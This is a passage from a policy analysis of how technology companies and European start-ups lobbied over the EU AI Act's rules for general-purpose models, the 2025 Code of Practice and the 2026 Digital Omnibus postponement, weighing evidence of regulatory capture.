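The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had all visited European leaders by the summer, and meetings at the Commission peaked in June and July. But the Council was still considering binding rules for the strongest models in October, so something else probably changed the three governments' minds. Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, told Narayanan in *In A Byte* that the involvement of European companies, above all Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, was what "really changed matters".

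In the summer of 2023, about 150 European companies signed an open letter against Parliament's text. They warned that it would regulate foundation models heavily, bring "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks", and leave Europe less productive than the United States. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and then an adviser to Mistral, helped initiate the letter and argued that the rules would in practice prohibit European language models.

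This argument has merit, because much of the work of testing and documenting a model is the same whether the developer has about 20 employees, as Mistral did, or more than 100,000, as Google did. Google can spread the cost over far more customers, and Article 28b made no exception for small developers. The Spanish plan largely met the objection by reserving the heaviest duties for the most capable models. But Mistral wanted to build models that could compete with OpenAI's, and it had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding, so it could expect its own models to reach the top category.

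Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) examined the start-ups' access to government in a joint report with the campaign groups LobbyControl (German) and Observatoire des Multinationales (French). Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat. The company argued in its papers that the law should regulate applications, not models, which became the German government's position. In France, Mistral and another start-up, Dust, had dinner with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next, though the quoted remark doesn't mention the AI Act.

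O's position was awkward. As a minister in 2022, he had said that "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from the United States. The joint report says that France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. His new job may have changed his mind, but he may also have been reacting to Article 28b, since no draft in 2022 had contained anything like it.

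The report also argues that the start-ups were less independent of American companies than they suggested. Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta, and the former Google head Eric Schmidt had invested in the company. In February 2024, two months after the final negotiations, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the negotiations, reported that people involved had noticed Big Tech lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing its "dirty work". Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft.

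The report contains no document showing that it was. The investment was small compared with the €105 million Mistral already had, and Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules. The two companies' shared interests are enough to explain what Bertuzzi's sources saw.

Industrial policy explains the governments' behaviour better than American lobbying does. France wanted a European rival to ChatGPT. Vranken reports in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI" after meeting French and Italian officials and industry representatives in October. France, Germany and Italy also objected to an earlier idea for a code that would bind only the largest, mostly American, providers, because they feared customers would then trust smaller European ones less. A government acting for Google or Microsoft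 would have had no reason to fear that. But Google and Microsoft had argued since 2022 that the law should regulate uses and not models, so their case was already familiar when the start-ups took it up.

### What the Act requires

After 36 hours of talks in December 2023, the negotiators agreed on binding duties instead of the self-regulation the three governments had wanted. The duties cover all "general-purpose AI models", the final Act's term for foundation models, and are stricter for those with "systemic risk".

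Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the stricter category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about four weeks to do that many. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. According to the joint report, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in March 2024.

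Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model doesn't belong in the stricter category, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

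- keep technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it and comply with the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including requests by rights holders not to use their work;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

The second duty helps firms such as the maker of the supermarket's recruitment software. Developers who release a model under an open licence and publish its parameters are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

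Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with either article, but the duties apply whether or not they sign it.

### What the companies won and lost

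| Issue | What companies asked for | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Microsoft: only the most capable. Google: only the most capable, and only in high-risk uses | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, stricter ones for those with systemic risk |
| Independent experts | Microsoft: remove the references to them | Providers must test models with systemic risk, but can do it themselves |
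| Copyright | Google, Microsoft and Meta: no disclosure duty | A public summary of training content and a copyright policy |
| Energy | Microsoft: energy efficiency only. Google and Meta: also opposed to reporting environmental impact | Providers record energy consumption but need not publish it |
| Chatbots | Microsoft: disclosure only for images, audio and video. Google: only for deepfakes | Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |

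The companies' clearest success was on independent experts. Article 55 doesn't mention them, and Annex XI, which lists what the documentation must contain, refers to "internal and/or external" testing. The companies also did well on energy. The Annex requires only "known or estimated" consumption, much less than the sustainability standards Parliament wanted.

The companies lost badly on copyright. Parliament had wanted providers of generative models to summarize the copyrighted material used in training. The Act requires providers of every general-purpose model to summarize all training content and to have a copyright policy. The companies also lost on chatbots. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that since 2 August 2026 providers have had to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. The duty to mark AI-generated content,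 including text, took effect the same day, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

The companies got mixed results on which models the rules cover. Google failed to limit the rules to high-risk uses or to prevent a threshold based on computing power, but the separate category for widely used systems disappeared. Microsoft came closer to what it wanted, because the duties for less capable models are fairly light.

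Corporate Europe Observatory sees the outcome as a major victory for Big Tech, since the final text dropped most of the duties Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights, and left "only a set of transparency rules" for most models. That description of the rules is largely true for smaller models, but developers of the largest models, most of them American, still have to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to those rights. Smaller developers gained more. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said it was "fine" after "significant improvements on the finish line".

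## Did the companies accept the rules once the Act was law?

The AI Act does not explain in detail how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission left that to a Code of Practice. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the voluntary Code as a way to help companies comply while other bodies write technical standards. Because the Code would settle much of what the Act's duties meant in practice, companies that had lobbied over the Act had good reason to lobby over the Code too.

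Thirteen independent experts began work on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment on their drafts. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

### Who had access to the drafters?

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in April 2025, draws on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers. It reports that companies developing general-purpose models had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen of the companies on the reported guest list, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations attended larger meetings, where they could submit questions in advance and vote on each other's, but could not unmute themselves. Sources said they were promised minutes of the developers'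 workshops but never received them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google saw the opposite imbalance, complaining to the Commission in January 2025 that "model developers [were] heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, but a place in a small workshop gives far more influence than a place in a meeting of hundreds.

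Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had engaged "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence. He said the Commission had included civil society, though the Act did not require it to, and had given the companies that would have to apply the Code direct access. The drafters did need developers to tell them which tests were feasible, but they could still have circulated the minutes.

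The investigation also criticised the consultants who supported the drafting. While working on the Code, the French firm Wavestone was also helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and it won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Accenture, a partner of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, had bought the Italian consultancy Intellera in April 2024. The third contractor, the Centre for European Policy Studies, is a Brussels think tank. Its corporate members, which include Google, Meta and Microsoft, pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

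Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic. The consultants mostly organised meetings and collected questions, but insiders said the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have done real damage, though the investigation gives no example of one.

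In June 2025, the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they said the Commission had not answered their earlier criticism. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, does not appear to have published a decision. In the spring of 2026, she had three open inquiries on AI, none of them about the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

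### Discrimination and copyright, draft by draft

The second draft, of December 2024, would have required providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks or a loss of human oversight, but let them decide whether to look at "additional risks". It classed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Google and Microsoft each wrote to national governments, in identical words, that considering this risk should be optional, and the third draft, of March 2025, made it optional. Under that draft, a provider would need to consider discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the problem and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model.

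That condition could excuse developers from assessing many risks. Suppose a leading model gives lower ratings to job applicants with foreign-sounding names. The supermarket that ranks 5,000 applicants with it would get skewed results, as would every other employer using the model. The developer would have had to look for such a bias under the second draft, but under the third it could argue that much weaker models have the same bias, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

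The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or at least copied from the same source, perhaps a trade association. It does not show why the drafters agreed. The old argument that harm depends on how a customer uses a model is somewhat persuasive here, but a bias against foreign names would come from the model itself.

The drafters partly reversed themselves in July. The final Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not on the list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. That requirement is firmer than the one in the third draft, though the developer still decides, at least at first, whether a bias in its model is serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

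On copyright, the second draft would have required "due diligence" on datasets obtained from others. A two-page paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, objected that this duty was unclear and would create "substantial liability risk", and recommended that due diligence "be subject to 'reasonable efforts'". The paper doesn't name its author, but Germany's lobby register does. Google Germany's entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), shows that the company sent the paper to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025. The third draft, a few weeks later, would have required providers only to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets.

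The match does not prove that the drafters took the wording from Google, because "reasonable efforts" is a stock legal phrase and other companies also wanted weaker copyright rules. The paper shows what Google wanted, and Google got at least that much on this point, since the final Code has no separate duty to check third-party datasets.

Google was less candid about who was writing the Code. The paper for the finance ministry described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". A German version that Google sent to members of the Bundestag the same day, *AI Act Code of Practice*, more accurately described their leaders as scientists and academic experts.

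Other copyright rules survived or became stricter. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when collecting data and to keep their web crawlers away from known piracy sites. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, said the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse since the previous draft. In urheber.info's *Erste Einschätzung des finalen Code of Practice vom 10.7.2025* (2025), authors objected that developers need only describe their training data in general terms, such as "web crawling", without naming the works they used.

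In its paper, Google also opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments. It had a fair procedural point, because lawmakers had dropped Parliament's requirement for independent experts in 2023, and the drafters were bringing it back through a voluntary document. The drafters mostly kept the requirement. Under the final Code, signatories are expected to have outside evaluators test their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

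The companies did better on energy, which Google had also raised. When data is missing, the Code seems in some circumstances to excuse providers from the Act's duty to document energy consumption. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman that this broke the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told him that it could only approve or reject the Code as a whole. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to justify that position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

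Lagodinsky and four other members, including Benifei and Voss, also protested that the Commission had allowed late cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk. They wrote that Parliament had not seen the changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. Benifei still thought he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright.

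### Who signed the Code, and why?

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were on the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, but Meta did not sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

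Meta had announced its refusal in February, five months before the text was final. In a confidential paper, it called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI said that it supported AI safety but that the Code's copyright rules went too far and other parts would harm innovation.

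Some companies signed more enthusiastically than others. Anthropic praised the Code for promoting transparency, safety and accountability. OpenAI presented its signature as a commitment to giving Europeans capable and secure AI. Microsoft's Smith had said beforehand only that the company would probably sign and that he welcomed the Commission's direct engagement with industry. Google signed but still worried that the Act and the Code would slow AI in Europe, citing copyright, delays in approving products and the exposure of trade secrets.

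Mistral's position was the oddest. Early in 2025, its chief executive, Mensch, said that Europe's main problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, rather than regulation. In early July Mistral joined dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, and about a week later it backed the Code.

Signing had practical advantages. The Commission promised signatories "streamlined compliance" and said it would focus on whether they followed the Code (European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025)). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Even a company that disliked the whole Code might have signed, because it would otherwise have had to design its own way of complying and persuade the Commission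 that it worked.

A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company agrees with the rules, but better evidence that it thinks it can operate under them. This undercuts some of the earlier warnings. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) describes a pattern of complaining first and complying later. Its example is Google, which once said it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten" and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. But by the time Google signed the Code, the drafters had changed several of the rules it had objected to, so its complaints about those rules may have been sincere.

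Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati also argue that lobbying for a weaker Code contradicts the companies' claims to act in the public interest. Opposition to one draft is weak evidence of a contradiction. The evidence is stronger when a company opposed something it had itself proposed. OpenAI and Microsoft called in 2023 for outside testing of the most capable models, and both later signed a Code that includes it. Signing was consistent with what they had called for, although Microsoft had tried in the meantime to remove independent experts from the Act. Meta's refusal to sign the Code is not evidence of hypocrisy either, because Meta said openly that it opposed the rules.

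Whether signatories keep to the Code matters more. There is little evidence yet, because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

### What changed in the Digital Omnibus?

The Code did not affect the rules for high-risk systems. Most of those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

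Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared the proposal with industry's lobbying papers and found three matches on the AI Act. Parliament and the Council did not accept all of them.

| Commission's proposal | What industry had asked for | What lawmakers adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the high-risk duties | CCIA and DigitalEurope: wait at least 12 months after standards are available. Meta: pause the Act | Postponement to fixed dates |
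| End registration for listed systems that their providers consider not high-risk | Dot Europe: the same. DigitalEurope: abolish all registration | Registration apparently kept |
| Let providers of all AI systems use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias | Google and the Information Technology Industry Council: the same, and for general-purpose models too | Wider use, apparently only where strictly necessary |

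DigitalEurope and Dot Europe are trade associations whose members include the largest technology companies.

Registration mattered because the public register is one of the few ways outsiders can learn that a provider has exempted its own system. Leufer of Access Now called the proposed deletion "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". Dot Europe argued that a provider with concrete reasons to think its system is safe should not have to register it. But without a register, authorities would often not know which providers to ask for their reasons.

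Google had a stronger case for its request to use sensitive data to reduce discrimination in general-purpose models. A developer that wants to know whether its model treats ethnic minorities worse may need data on people's ethnicity, and the Act allowed the use of such data for this purpose only in high-risk systems. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl replied that statistical corrections for bias often fail and that the exception would let companies collect more intimate data. The request was also hard to reconcile with Google's position earlier in 2025, when it opposed an obligation to check general-purpose models for large-scale discrimination.

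The Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, invited the companies and associations to reply to the comparison. According to the Centre's *EU*, Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond. Most of the replies the Centre published deal with a later report on consumer law. The three companies' failure to reply does not show that they accept the comparison, but it leaves their lobbying papers as the best account of their position.

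Parliament approved the AI part of the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council approved it on 29 June. The start date for the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and education, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*). The start date for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

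The maker of the supermarket's recruitment software got sixteen more months to comply. The Act will not require it to check its training data for bias or to let a recruiter overrule the ranking until December 2027, although laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to the supermarket. Many of the firms that benefit are specialist software makers, not Google or Microsoft. The duties for general-purpose models, which concern the largest developers most directly, have applied since August 2025.

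Lawmakers also tightened the Act in places. As EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports, they banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, after a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok. They also gave companies less extra time to mark AI-generated content than the Commission had proposed. But they stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery and created a way to limit its rules where product laws, such as those on toys and lifts, already contain similar ones.

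### Why did the EU agree to a delay?

Lawmakers' stated reason was that the technical standards were late. Parliament's official summary gives the aim as ensuring that "the necessary standards and support measures are in place" (European Parliament). An earlier Council text also mentioned late guidance and national authorities that were not ready, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

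The lack of standards was a real problem. The Act requires a recruitment system to be accurate, for instance, but leaves the methods of measuring accuracy largely to the standards. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Without one, the provider has to guess how many errors are too many, and may have to redo its tests when the standard arrives. A wrong guess does more harm to a small company than to a large one. CCIA and DigitalEurope made the same argument, which is a good one regardless of who makes it.

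The comparison by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl therefore shows that the companies got a delay they wanted, but it does not show that they caused it. It also concentrates on requests that the Commission met. Meta wanted a pause in the whole Act, and DigitalEurope wanted to abolish all registration of AI systems, but the Commission proposed neither. Even the delay differed slightly from what the associations had asked for, because its fixed dates give companies no extra time if the standards are late again.

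According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release on the EU diplomatic service's website, EU leaders had called for simpler rules across the economy, not just for AI, and the Commission had put forward ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects including farming, chemicals, cars and defence. Technology companies had an obvious interest in using this programme, but they did not create all of it.

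The US government also opposed the EU's rules. Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that European regulation could "kill" AI. In April the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter that criticised the Code and, according to press reports, urged it to pause the Act. When companies signed the Code that August, the US government accused the Commission of forcing them to. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the companies "weaponised" the government, but the administration had its own objections to EU digital rules and, unlike the companies, could threaten tariffs. The companies and the administration wanted much the same thing, so the effects of their campaigns are hard to separate.

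Some critics thought the changes were too small. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus was "more cosmetic than real", since it mostly postponed the demands. If she is right, providers will face the same difficulties in December 2027. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies and business groups in several industries complained that the EU's wider simplification drive was slow, costly and complicated. Their discontent makes it harder to argue that industry dictated the result, though companies can still gain a lot from lobbying when they get only part of what they asked for.

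### Do news reports show regulatory capture?

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation, including lobbying, meeting privately with regulators and hiring former officials. They tested the list on 25 articles, then applied it to 75 Reuters news stories, and found 249 instances across all 100. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and breaches or contentious readings of existing law. The most common arguments used to justify capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

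All three arguments appeared in the disputes over the Code and the Omnibus. Google warned in a paper for the German finance ministry that the Code would "hamper Europe's ability to innovate", and the Commission gave similar reasons for simplifying its own laws. The study shows that officials as well as companies make these arguments.

Birhane and colleagues state, however, that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their figure of 249 counts instances that journalists reported, so a heavily covered dispute can produce many and a quiet meeting none. They also describe the Code as diluted until human rights protections became optional, which fits the third draft better than the final one. And an argument can serve a company's interests and still be correct. Raposo's complaint about excessive demands resembles what the companies told officials, and judging it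 requires knowing what compliance with the high-risk rules costs and how much harm it prevents.
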